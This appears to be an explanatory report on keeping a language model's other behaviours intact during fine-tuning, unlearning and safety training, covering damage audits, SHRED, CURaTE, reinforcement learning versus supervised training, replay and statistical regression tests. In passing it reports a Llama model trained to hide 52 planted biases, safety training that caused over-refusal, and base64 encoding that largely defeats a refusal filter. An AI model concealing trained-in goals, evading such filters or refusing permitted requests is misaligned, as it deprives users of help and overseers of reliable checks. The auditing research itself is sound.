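One Gemma model was trained to assume that the user is female. The method did not detect this assumption, and neither did a rival method that uses an interpretability tool to compare the answers. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed it, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently. The method did find unintended damage. The new model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, and it seemed to invent facts more often. The claim about invented facts had a frequency of 26.5%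 and an accuracy of 72.0%, so the old model was worse in more than a quarter of the relevant cases.

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Whether these changes are damage depends on the user, since a table helps in a report but is useless to someone listening to the answer.

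### Looking beneath the answers

A change may be present in a model's probabilities before it affects what the model writes. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) looks for such changes by comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary text. At each position, the method finds the 100 possible next tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts which tokens appear in these lists most often. About 1,000 passages with 30 positions each are enough. For instance, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking gives "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text.

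They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given 52 biases and then trained to conceal them. All the biases concern what AI reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate. In one pass, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". It found no recognisably related tokens for the rest, which make up as much as two thirds of the total.

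Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them, and an auditor without that knowledge would have a harder job. The list also included "aluminum", "calcium" and "atomic", which come from a bias towards quoting atomic numbers, but those words could suggest many other things. Still, in separate tests with simpler fine-tunes, an AI agent identified the subject of the training more accurately when it had the token list.

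The results depend on the text given to the models. Spanish and multilingual passages revealed words for colours, which belong to a bias about answers in Spanish. Mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. The method also counts only tokens whose scores have risen, so it is better suited to finding what a model has learned than what it has lost. If a model had become worse at Welsh, the method might not detect it unless something else had replaced the Welsh words.

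*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced MNEME, a method that looks for losses as well as gains but needs access to the models' activations. It runs about 200 million tokens of general text through both models and trains a crosscoder, a network that describes both sets of activations with one shared dictionary of roughly 100,000 features. Only a few features are active at a time, so each tends to stand for something recognisable. The method then estimates how strongly each model uses each feature. A language model reads the texts that most activate a changed feature and gives the feature a description and a short label, such as "chemistry".

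On three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, the labels identified with 92% to 98% accuracy which MMLU subjects had declined. In the test on emergent misalignment, which used the harder MMLU-Pro, 8.5% of the subjects the method flagged had not declined, and it missed 37% of those that had.

The figures for harmful behaviour are less informative. Kassem and colleagues report that MNEME detected 68.2% of the misaligned behaviours with no false alarms, though their introduction puts the accuracy at 50%. In these results accuracy always equals recall and precision is always 100%, as happens when every test case is a real change and false alarms are therefore impossible. On a model whose safety had declined after harmless fine-tuning, MNEME scored 92.9%, while GPT-4o scored 94.1% by guessing the effects of such training without looking at the model.

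### Adding a discovery to the preservation set

If a comparison suggests that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests now writes worse Welsh, the developer should first check this on enough new Welsh prompts to rule out chance, and decide whether the change is damage.

The remedy depends on why the preservation set failed to prevent the damage, as the first section explained. Adding Welsh examples will help most if the Welsh prompts are very different from everything in the set, and less if the set already included similar prompts but protected them too weakly.

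New examples should cover the behaviour and not just the prompt that exposed it. For Welsh, these might be letters, summaries and conversations on several subjects. The developer should keep some of them out of training to test whether the protection extends beyond the examples used. It partly did when harmless prompts were added to SAVeR².

The developer must also choose how to protect the new examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on replayed data prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data, so the penalty is the natural choice wherever the old model's answers were good.

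Repeating the intervention from the original model is usually safer than repairing the damaged one, because a repair is another intervention with its own side effects. If repeating it is impractical, a repair can still help. Kassem and colleagues partly reversed some damage by retraining models on the texts that most strongly activated the affected features. Either way, the developer has to compare the models again, since protecting Welsh may have shifted the damage to other behaviours. Expanding the preservation set indefinitely also has drawbacks. *Forgetting in Language Models* finds that a model's limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable, even with replay.

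### When a search finds nothing

A search may find no damage only because its prompts didn't trigger any. If an intervention has damaged the model's answers to one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no affected prompts. Methods that group similar differences need several examples to detect a pattern. If they need three, the chance that the sample contains enough is only 8%. A change that harms one user in 1,000 could still affect many people.

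Targeted prompts improve the odds of finding unlisted damage. A developer who suspects that a model makes assumptions about gender can ask it for gift ideas or clothing advice, instead of waiting for such requests to turn up in a random sample. But the developer has to suspect a problem first, so targeted prompts can't replace a broad search.

The developer can also measure how sensitive a search is by planting a known change in a copy of the model and checking whether the search finds it. The hidden biases in Llama and the assumed female user in Gemma were both planted for tests of this kind. But the detection rate applies only to changes like the planted one. A developer who had tested the language-model comparison only on the financial model would have trusted it too much. It found risky financial advice on 17 of 500 prompts but completely missed the assumption about gender.

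## Can other behaviours be kept without a preservation set?

A preservation set stays incomplete however carefully a developer searches for damage, and sometimes the developer has no suitable data to put in it. For example, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model may not have access to the model's original training data. Curated examples also take time to collect, and Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) add in *SHRED* that a retain set can bias the model towards the domain the set comes from.

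Several methods do without a preservation set, but all of them still keep the edited model close to some reference. This may be the original model's predictions on the text to be forgotten, its answers to the new task, a sample of general web text, or the original weights.

### Using the forget text as its own reference

SHRED unlearns a text using only that text and the original model. It relies on the fact that a few words in a memorised sentence carry most of the information, while the rest is ordinary language that the model can easily predict.

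1. Run the original model over the forget text and record the probability it gives each token. Leave out the opening tokens, which are hard to predict only because they have little context.
2. Mark the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities. These tend to be names, dates and technical terms.
3. At each marked position, remove the memorised token from the model's predictions and rescale the rest. If the model gives "June" 0.6, "March" 0.3 and "August" 0.1, the new target is "March" 0.75 and "August" 0.25.
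4. At the unmarked positions, keep the original predictions as the target.
5. Train the model to match all these targets, using KL divergence.

The unmarked tokens serve as a preservation set. When Hu and colleagues marked every token, leaving no preservation set, the balance between forgetting and preserving ability got worse.

The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the four benchmarks used to test SHRED. A lower target score means more forgetting.

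| Benchmark | Target, before | Target, after | Preserved ability tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, news | 58.4 | 20.2 | Retained news | 55.2 | 38.9 |
| MUSE, books | 59.4 | 23.7 | Retained book material | 66.9 | 51.9 |
| RWKU, famous people | 80.1 | 27.7 | Five general abilities | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| Hubble, facts about entities | 100.0 | 11.3 | MMLU | 50.1 | 51.2 |
| Hubble, literature | 19.7 | 17.6 | MMLU | 50.1 | 50.5 |

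The model's MMLU scores did not fall, but it lost between a fifth and a third of its score on retained material from the same domain as the text it was meant to forget. A model retrained without that text scored 55.0 on the retained news, so nearly all of that loss was avoidable.

The fourth benchmark, TOFU, shows the same pattern. The average probability the model gave to right answers about other invented authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Its overall utility score still rose from 0.63 to 0.66, because that score also covers real authors and world facts, where the model improved.

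Hu and colleagues conclude that SHRED gives the best trade-off between forgetting and preservation on all four benchmarks, ahead of methods that use a retain set. Their main results don't quite support this for RWKU, where CEU, a method that uses a retain set, forgot slightly more (26.5) and preserved slightly more (58.2) than SHRED. However, CEU scored zero on both measures for the MUSE books, and SHRED had no such collapse.

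The RWKU score combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, trivia and fluency. None of the four benchmarks tests whether the model can still write code or will answer harmless requests that look dangerous.

SHRED also works only if the forget text contains the knowledge to be removed. On a test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, accuracy fell by only about three to five points because much of the knowledge tested was not in the forget text. This limits SHRED's use for removing a whole dangerous subject.

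### Leaving the model unchanged

*CURaTE* avoids damaging the model's weights by leaving them unchanged. It puts a filter in front of the model instead, so it is not an intervention in the strict sense. The filter is a small embedding model, with about 109 million parameters, that stores an embedding of each question the model should no longer answer. If a user's prompt is close enough to a stored question, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise, the original model answers.

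The developers trained the filter on 6,000 ordinary questions, together with paraphrases and lookalikes with different answers. Training pulled the paraphrases together and pushed the lookalikes apart. The method needs no retain data for a new request, but the lookalikes serve a similar purpose. Averaged over four benchmarks, 90% of the filter's refusals were correct when it was trained with lookalikes, compared with 58% when randomly chosen questions replaced them.

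After three rounds of requests on TOFU, the similarity between the system's answers and the forgotten answers fell from 0.51 to 0.04. Scores on real authors and world facts did not change, and the score on retained authors fell from 0.97 to 0.96. The other tests of preserved behaviour covered different facts about the same people, science topics outside the request, common sense, and lookalike questions.

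Scores fell most on the lookalikes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the lookalike score fell from 0.70 to 0.59, while the common-sense score fell by only about one point out of 100. Each figure comes from a single run, and the developers set the filter's threshold separately for each benchmark.

The filter's errors are unusually easy to find. The model handles any prompt the filter lets through as it did before, so a developer can run the filter over a large log of real prompts and read the ones it would refuse, without generating any answers. But the knowledge remains in the model, and encoding a question in base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits, largely defeats the filter. A filter of this kind also can't teach the model a new skill.

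### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source. In on-policy training, the current version of the model generates the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most reinforcement learning on language models works this way.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using the same prompts for both. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Because settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each approach could reach. Six benchmarks measured older skills, including common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. As the new skill improved, those scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with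 supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

To find out why, they compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. A method that contrasted right and wrong answers from other sources did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the model also learned from wrong answers.

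Shenfeld and colleagues also found that they could predict forgetting without testing any old skill. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $\pi$ the new one. Their predictor is the average divergence on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

They examined this relationship most closely in a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, measuring how much it forgot about images of clothing. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

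Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network for a direct test. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many labellings were correct. They calculated the correct labelling closest to the original network's predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, which suggests that staying close to the old outputs reduces forgetting, whatever the training method.

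A small example shows why on-policy training tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose a model answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and both B and C are right. Keeping only the right answers and rescaling gives 60% B and 40% C. The KL divergence from the original, $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A teacher that always answers C is also always right, but its divergence from the original is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

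Shenfeld and colleagues prove that rescaling gives the closest distribution that is always right. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest such distribution that the model can represent. But the proof doesn't fully explain the experiments, because it concerns $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was $\text{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$.

### Later tests of RL's Razor

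*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same advantage in larger models. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. All figures are percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | New task | Supervised, gain | Supervised, drop | GRPO, gain | GRPO, drop |
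|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

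The answers have to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on correct answers it had written before training began, it still forgot a lot. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting. This may help explain why rewording safety examples once, as Xie and colleagues did, recovered only part of the lost reasoning.

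The link between divergence and forgetting was weaker here, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. After training on general knowledge, one small Llama model had a divergence of 39 and lost 35 points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, the same model had a divergence of 71 and lost none, so no single limit on divergence would be safe for every task. Answer length may explain part of the discrepancy, since longer answers give the original and trained models more tokens on which to differ.

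In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also causes forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does. That could be a problem for safety training if the original model rarely refuses, because there are then few refusals to reinforce.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where the relationship seems to reverse. Their reinforcement-learning model kept more of its old skills than a supervised one, even though its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. This is only a partial counterexample because they measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, studied a single 3-billion-parameter model, and started the reinforcement learning from the supervised model.

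Training on the model's own answers doesn't always keep it close to the original. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of it supplies a target for every token. The copy has seen extra information, such as the solution. The answers are on-policy, but the copy may favour one style of reasoning even when many others would succeed.

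In one experiment, models were trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With self-distillation, the competition mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but fell to 34.4% by the end. The tool-use score was 48.9% before any training and 9.9% at the end. Another version of self-distillation collapsed after the third stage. With GRPO, the model learned more slowly at first but finished above the original model in every category.

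Self-distillation did the most damage to tasks at intermediate distances from the training data, as measured by text embeddings. Very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. A developer who protects only the tasks most similar to a new one could therefore miss the worst losses.

### Replaying general text

A developer can also mix broad pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. This text is still a preservation set, but the developer doesn't have to choose which behaviours to include.

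Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested this in small models with 150 million parameters. They trained each model on about 4 billion tokens, mostly general web text, with only 4 million distinct tokens on the target subject (mathematics, code or instruction following). They varied the share of general text in fine-tuning and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

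Replay improved performance on the target itself. Without it, the models would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much target data to do as well. Replay no longer helped when most of the target data had already appeared during pretraining. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay may reduce overfitting to a small dataset or limit the sudden rise in loss when fine-tuning begins.

They also fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Llama's training data are not public, so they replayed similar public datasets. Replay raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2%.

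These gains weaken the usual objection that preserving old behaviour must slow learning. There is much less evidence that replay preserves old behaviour. Kotha and Liang measured forgetting only as loss on general web text, the same kind of text they replayed. Replay reduced that loss, but they did not test whether particular skills survived. In Jin and Ren's experiments, random replay of pretraining text did not prevent the decline in instruction following, a skill models learn mostly after pretraining.

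Rare behaviours also get little protection. Basque makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, so a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain only three or four in Basque. Replay also takes more computation. If half of the fine-tuning steps use general text, the developer needs twice as many steps to cover the same target data.

### Limiting the change to the weights

The last approach restricts the update itself. For any behaviour $b$, listed or not, the first-order change in loss satisfies

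$$|g(b)\cdot D| \le \lVert g(b)\rVert\,\lVert D\rVert.$$

Under the first-order model, an update changes a behaviour's loss by at most the length of the update times the length of that loss's gradient. A small enough update therefore can't do much damage to any behaviour, but it can't change the target much either. If the target's gradient has length 2, lowering its loss by 1 requires an update of length at least 0.5. An update of length 0.5 could also raise the loss on an unlisted behaviour by as much as 1 if its gradient has the same length. The developer doesn't know the gradient length for an unlisted behaviour.

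Weight averaging shrinks an update after training. If $W_0$ holds the old weights and $W_1$ the new ones, the merged model uses

$$W = (1-s)W_0 + sW_1.$$

Scaling the update by $s = 0.5$ halves every first-order effect, including the improvement on the target. The trade-off gets better only where damage grows faster than the improvement, for example where damage is quadratic in the size of the update.

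Wang and colleagues tried averaging on a model trained in mathematics by self-distillation. Simple averaging raised the score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%. The score on logic puzzles recovered less, rising from 74.5% to 76.4%, compared with 81.6% originally. A second version also kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix.

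| Model | Competition maths | GPQA | Logic puzzles | Calling software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7 | 62.9 | 81.6 | 76.3 |
| After maths training | 56.4 | 58.7 | 74.5 | 77.7 |
| Averaged, strongest directions only | 50.2 | 61.6 | 79.4 | 75.2 |

This version recovered more than two thirds of the losses on GPQA and logic and kept about three quarters of the gain in mathematics. But the score for calling software tools, which had risen during training, ended slightly below its original level. In the safety experiments of Sun, Zhang and colleagues, averaging lost a larger share of the gain, about half of the improvement in resistance to jailbreaks.

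Low-rank methods such as LoRA limit how many directions the update can use in each layer, but not how far it moves along them. A large change along a single direction can be enough to damage a behaviour that depends on it.

Results with low-rank updates vary. A low-rank method protected reasoning in one of Xie and colleagues' safety experiments. In the comparison by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, LoRA lowered instruction following more than full fine-tuning did. Using LoRA with SHRED led to a similar rate of forgetting on the target but left general utility about eight points lower. Hu and colleagues suggest that preserving the predictions at unmarked tokens may require changes that a low-rank update can't make.

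### An average can't vouch for one behaviour

On-policy training reduced average forgetting in several models and tasks, often with no loss of performance on the new task, and it required no list of behaviours to preserve. Anyone who can grade a model's answers therefore has good reason to prefer it to training the model to imitate a different one.

Divergence on the new task is a single number, so a low value doesn't show which old behaviours the model has kept. The same value can occur with a gain in one behaviour and a loss in another.

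When Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on tool use, its average score over ten tests rose from 61.6% to 63.2%, but its score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 77.4%. SAVeR², also a reinforcement-learning method, had a more serious side effect, causing over-refusal when its training data included no harmless prompts.

To find out whether a model can still write Welsh after safety training, a developer has to ask the versions from before and after training to write some, because measuring how little the model changed on dangerous requests cannot show whether it kept that ability.

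## How should the set be divided and tested?

Asking the old and new models to write Welsh is a fair test only if the developer didn't use the same prompts to make the new model. Otherwise the new model may have memorised them, as happened with GradDiff in the unlearning experiments by Peleg and colleagues.

Using the prompts only to choose settings also spoils the test, though less obviously. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, scores them all on the same prompts and releases the one with the highest score. Each score depends partly on quality and partly on luck. The highest score probably reflects more good luck than most, so it overstates that version's quality.

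*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured this effect on models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Many developers accept an update whenever it beats the old model on the data they used to choose it. When tested on separate data, 12.5% to 25.6% of such updates were no better than the old model, depending on the collection of datasets. Among updates that had seemed to gain half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%.

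Testing many candidates makes a harmful release much more likely. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a choice among 100 candidates that all did slightly more harm than the developer would tolerate. Each candidate had at most a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. When the developer could release any candidate that passed, 97.5% of the trials ended in a harmful release. Dividing the 5% limit by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate using separate data and testing it once also kept the rate of harmful releases at the intended level.

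### Anchors, tuning set and audit set

The developer needs three separate sets of prompts. Training anchors are the preserved prompts that train or constrain the update. The developer uses a tuning set to choose settings, such as the weight $\lambda$ on preservation, and to pick one candidate update. The developer does not use the audit set until that choice is final.

Paraphrases, translations and other near-copies of a prompt should all go into the same set. Otherwise the audit partly tests memory.

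Some whole groups of behaviour should also stay out of the anchors. New prompts from a listed group show whether protection extends beyond the exact examples used, but only a group with no anchors shows what happens to unlisted behaviours. SUITE's most distant tiers, which appear only in its test, serve this purpose. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, 500 from each of 20 groups. One reasonable division is:

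| Groups | Anchors | Tuning set | Audit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 groups in all three sets | 100 each | 100 each | 300 each |
| 2 groups for tuning only | 0 | 500 each | 0 |
| 2 groups for the audit only | 0 | 0 | 500 each |
| Total prompts | 1,600 | 2,600 | 5,800 |

The two tuning-only groups let the developer choose settings that also spare behaviours without anchors. The audit set is the largest because its size determines how small a failure rate it can rule out. Training may need far fewer examples, since 50 per direction seemed enough to protect factual recall in one of the safety experiments by Sun and colleagues.

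If the audit finds damage in a group, the developer can add anchors for it and retrain. That group is then listed, and its audit prompts have influenced the model. Zhang, Wu and Qian treat any repair like this as a new attempt that needs new data, and they keep the old model in service in the meantime. A developer who expects to need several attempts should reserve some prompts and groups for later audits.

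When data are scarce, cross-fitting can replace a separate tuning set. Sunaryono's method divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, then rotates the parts. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. Across the five collections, this cut the share of accepted updates that were no better than the old model to at most 1.7%. Sunaryono still needed a separate, untouched set to measure that share.

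### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Over $N$ prompts, the negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{number of prompts the old model got right and the new one gets wrong}}{N}.$$

The change in accuracy is the rate of positive flips (errors that the new model corrects) minus the rate of negative flips. If an update fixes 50 of 1,000 prompts and breaks 50 others, accuracy is unchanged, but 5% of the prompts have regressed.

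Such cancellation is normal. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. The share of questions that changed from right to wrong or wrong to right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

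The measure comes from image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one network with the other would introduce new errors on roughly 5% of them. Positive-congruent training aims to reduce both errors and negative flips. The paper's main method, focal distillation, penalises differences from the old model's outputs and gives extra weight to images that the old model classified correctly. When the researchers retrained the same kind of network on ImageNet, a large image collection, focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

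Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same problem in language. When they fine-tuned BERT again with a different random seed, 2.3% to 4.2% of its answers on four tasks changed from right to wrong. They aimed to minimise training loss subject to a limit on these changes, called negative flips. Because flips are all-or-nothing, they give training no gradient, so the researchers replaced the limit with a KL penalty. They applied the penalty to training data and measured flips on other data.

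*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to larger language models and to written answers. It covers the case where a developer has fine-tuned one base model for a task and then moves to a newer one. The method trains a small set of added weights. Where the model being trained predicts the wrong next token, training pulls it towards the old version's predictions, and elsewhere towards the new version's.

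In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on a multiple-choice test from 10.3% to 6.1%. Accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, so part of the reduction may reflect a better model. In an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, where the new model was already much more accurate, negative flips rose from 3.1% to 3.3%. Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes.

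### A budget for lost answers

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) proposes ReFrain, a method that directly limits negative flips. ReFrain makes a model decline multiple-choice questions about images when none of the options is right. It scores how answerable each question looks and replaces the model's answer with "none of the above" if the score is below a threshold. The threshold is the highest one that keeps the loss of correct answers on a tuning set within a preset limit.

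The table shows results on separate data for a model that had already been fine-tuned to answer such questions. The losses and corrections are out of 5,626 answerable questions.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6 | | |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in tuning | 61.9 | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% allowed in tuning | 74.1 | 8 | 0 |
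| The same score with its default threshold | 92.2 | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, a rival training method | 64.7 | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary training to decline | 87.5 | 140 | 33 |

EmbLoRA's accuracy fell by only 0.37 points, even though it lost 62 correct answers. ReFrain can't correct old errors, and the trade-off for its small losses is that it declines fewer unanswerable questions than ordinary training does. Like the filter in *CURaTE*, it can't teach the model a new skill.

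Settings that lost no correct answers in tuning sometimes lost some on the separate data. In two models without the earlier fine-tuning, the strictest setting lost two correct answers on one and four on the other.

### How many prompts does a test need?

If an update breaks a share $p$ of the answers in some group, the chance that $n$ independent prompts from that group show no failures is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.01$, this drops below 5% at $n = 299$. So if about 300 such prompts show no failures, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the group's failure rate is below 1%. More generally, if $n$ prompts show no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

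A plan that allows one failure needs 473 prompts for the same conclusion. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because adding prompts after each failure until the result looks acceptable would raise the error rate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) gives a method that lets the developer stop at any time without raising the error rate.

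With twenty groups, there are twenty chances for a group to pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among them, leaving 0.25% for each. Each group then needs 597 prompts without a failure, or almost 12,000 in total, to give 95% confidence that every group's failure rate is at most 1%.

Fewer prompts, about 300 per group, are enough if the developer releases the model only when every group passes. Zhang and colleagues point out that this rule needs no correction. If one group is over the limit, the model can be released only if that group passes by luck, which has at most a 5% chance. The correction matters if the developer wants to report which groups passed even though others failed.

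A plan that allows no failures is also hard for good models to pass. A model that breaks 0.1% of answers, a tenth of the limit, would pass a single test of 299 prompts 74% of the time, but it would pass all twenty tests only about once in 400 attempts. A developer who wants good updates to pass needs more prompts and a plan that tolerates a few failures.

Copies of a prompt don't count as extra evidence. In a final check of ReFrain on new images, neither setting lost a correct answer on 912 answerable prompts, which were 228 questions with the options in four different orders. Treating all 912 prompts as independent would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of lost answers, while counting only the 228 questions gives 1.3%.

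### Random variation

Some scores flip even when the model hasn't changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on the same 25,282 questions with the same settings, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the hardware or the software that runs the model flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of them. Rounding error causes these flips, and it can grow as the model generates text.

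About half of the flips in the repeated run were losses. At that rate, an unchanged model would have a 14% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. A developer should therefore first run the old model against itself to learn how many flips to expect. The developer can also sample several answers to each prompt and count a failure only if the share of correct answers drops clearly. This reduces noise but does not replace testing more prompts.

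The scoring must also stay the same. In one of Singh's tests, changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same text raised a model's accuracy on maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Paired tests and acceptable losses

To test for a change in average accuracy, the developer should give both models the same prompts and compare their answers prompt by prompt. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of answers the edit broke and $c$ the number it fixed. If accuracy hasn't changed, each changed answer is equally likely to be broken or fixed, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b + c$ tosses of a fair coin. Kübler and colleagues recommend this test, a one-sided form of the one Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

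If an edit breaks 60 of 1,000 answers and fixes 40, accuracy falls by two points. If breaks and fixes were equally likely, the chance of 60 or more breaks among the 100 changed answers would be 2.8%, so this result is fairly strong evidence of a real loss. Treating the scores before and after the edit as independent would make the loss harder to detect, because at 70% accuracy the standard error of the difference would be about two points instead of one.

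Pairing can also reduce human labelling. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) labels only a sample of the prompts on which the two models differ. Where labels were needed, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The method works for classification and multiple-choice questions. Written answers almost always differ in some way, and the guarantee does not cover answers a judge has to grade.

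Failing to find a significant loss does not show that the loss is small. The developer should choose a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and require evidence that the true loss is smaller. Let $\hat D$ be the measured change in accuracy, $\sigma$ its standard error and $m$ the margin. At 95% confidence, the model passes if

$$\hat D - 1.645\,\sigma \ge -m.$$

Under a weaker rule, the model passes unless the test proves excessive harm. This changes the minus sign before $1.645\,\sigma$ to a plus, so a smaller, noisier test is easier to pass. Suppose accuracy has really fallen by 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. Zhang, Wu and Qian calculate that this model would be released 56% of the time under the weaker rule and less than 0.1% of the time under the stricter one.

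The developer must fix the margin before seeing the results. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of two points because a test of 2,000 items could not reliably support a smaller one, and advises a smaller margin where mistakes are serious.

Smaller margins need many more prompts. If a share $q$ of the answers flips in either direction and the true change is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about

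$$n = q\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2$$

prompts. With 10% flipping, as in the example of 50 fixed and 50 broken, a two-point margin takes about 1,550 prompts and a one-point margin about 6,200. Singh uses this formula for a stricter test that also limits gains, where it gives only about a 60% chance of passing. For a limit on losses alone, it is correct.

An accuracy margin still lets gains cancel losses. A developer who cares about particular users' answers needs a separate limit on negative flips.

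### Dividing the audit among groups

How many prompts each group should get depends on what the developer wants to learn. For group $j$, let $u_j$ be its share of use, $s_j$ the severity of damage there and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of damage from one prompt to another. The estimate of total harm adds up each group's average damage, weighted by $u_j s_j$. With $n_j$ prompts in each group, its variance is

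$$\sum_j \frac{(u_j s_j \sigma_j)^2}{n_j}.$$

For a fixed total, this is smallest when $n_j$ is proportional to $u_j s_j \sigma_j$. When every severity is 1, the rule is Neyman allocation, which statisticians have used since 1934.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 audit prompts for a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. One group, questions about what to do after an accidental overdose, makes up only 1% of use, but the developer counts a wrongful refusal there as 30 times as bad as a failure elsewhere. The worst-case column divides the prompts equally among the groups, which makes the least precise limit as tight as possible.

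| Group | Share of use | $\sigma_j$ | Average case | Worst case | Severity-weighted | Average case, minimum 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80% | 0.10 | 1,983 | 750 | 1,600 | 1,745 |
| Coding | 15% | 0.20 | 744 | 750 | 600 | 655 |
| Welsh | 4% | 0.25 | 248 | 750 | 200 | 300 |
| Accidental overdose | 1% | 0.10 | 25 | 750 | 600 | 300 |

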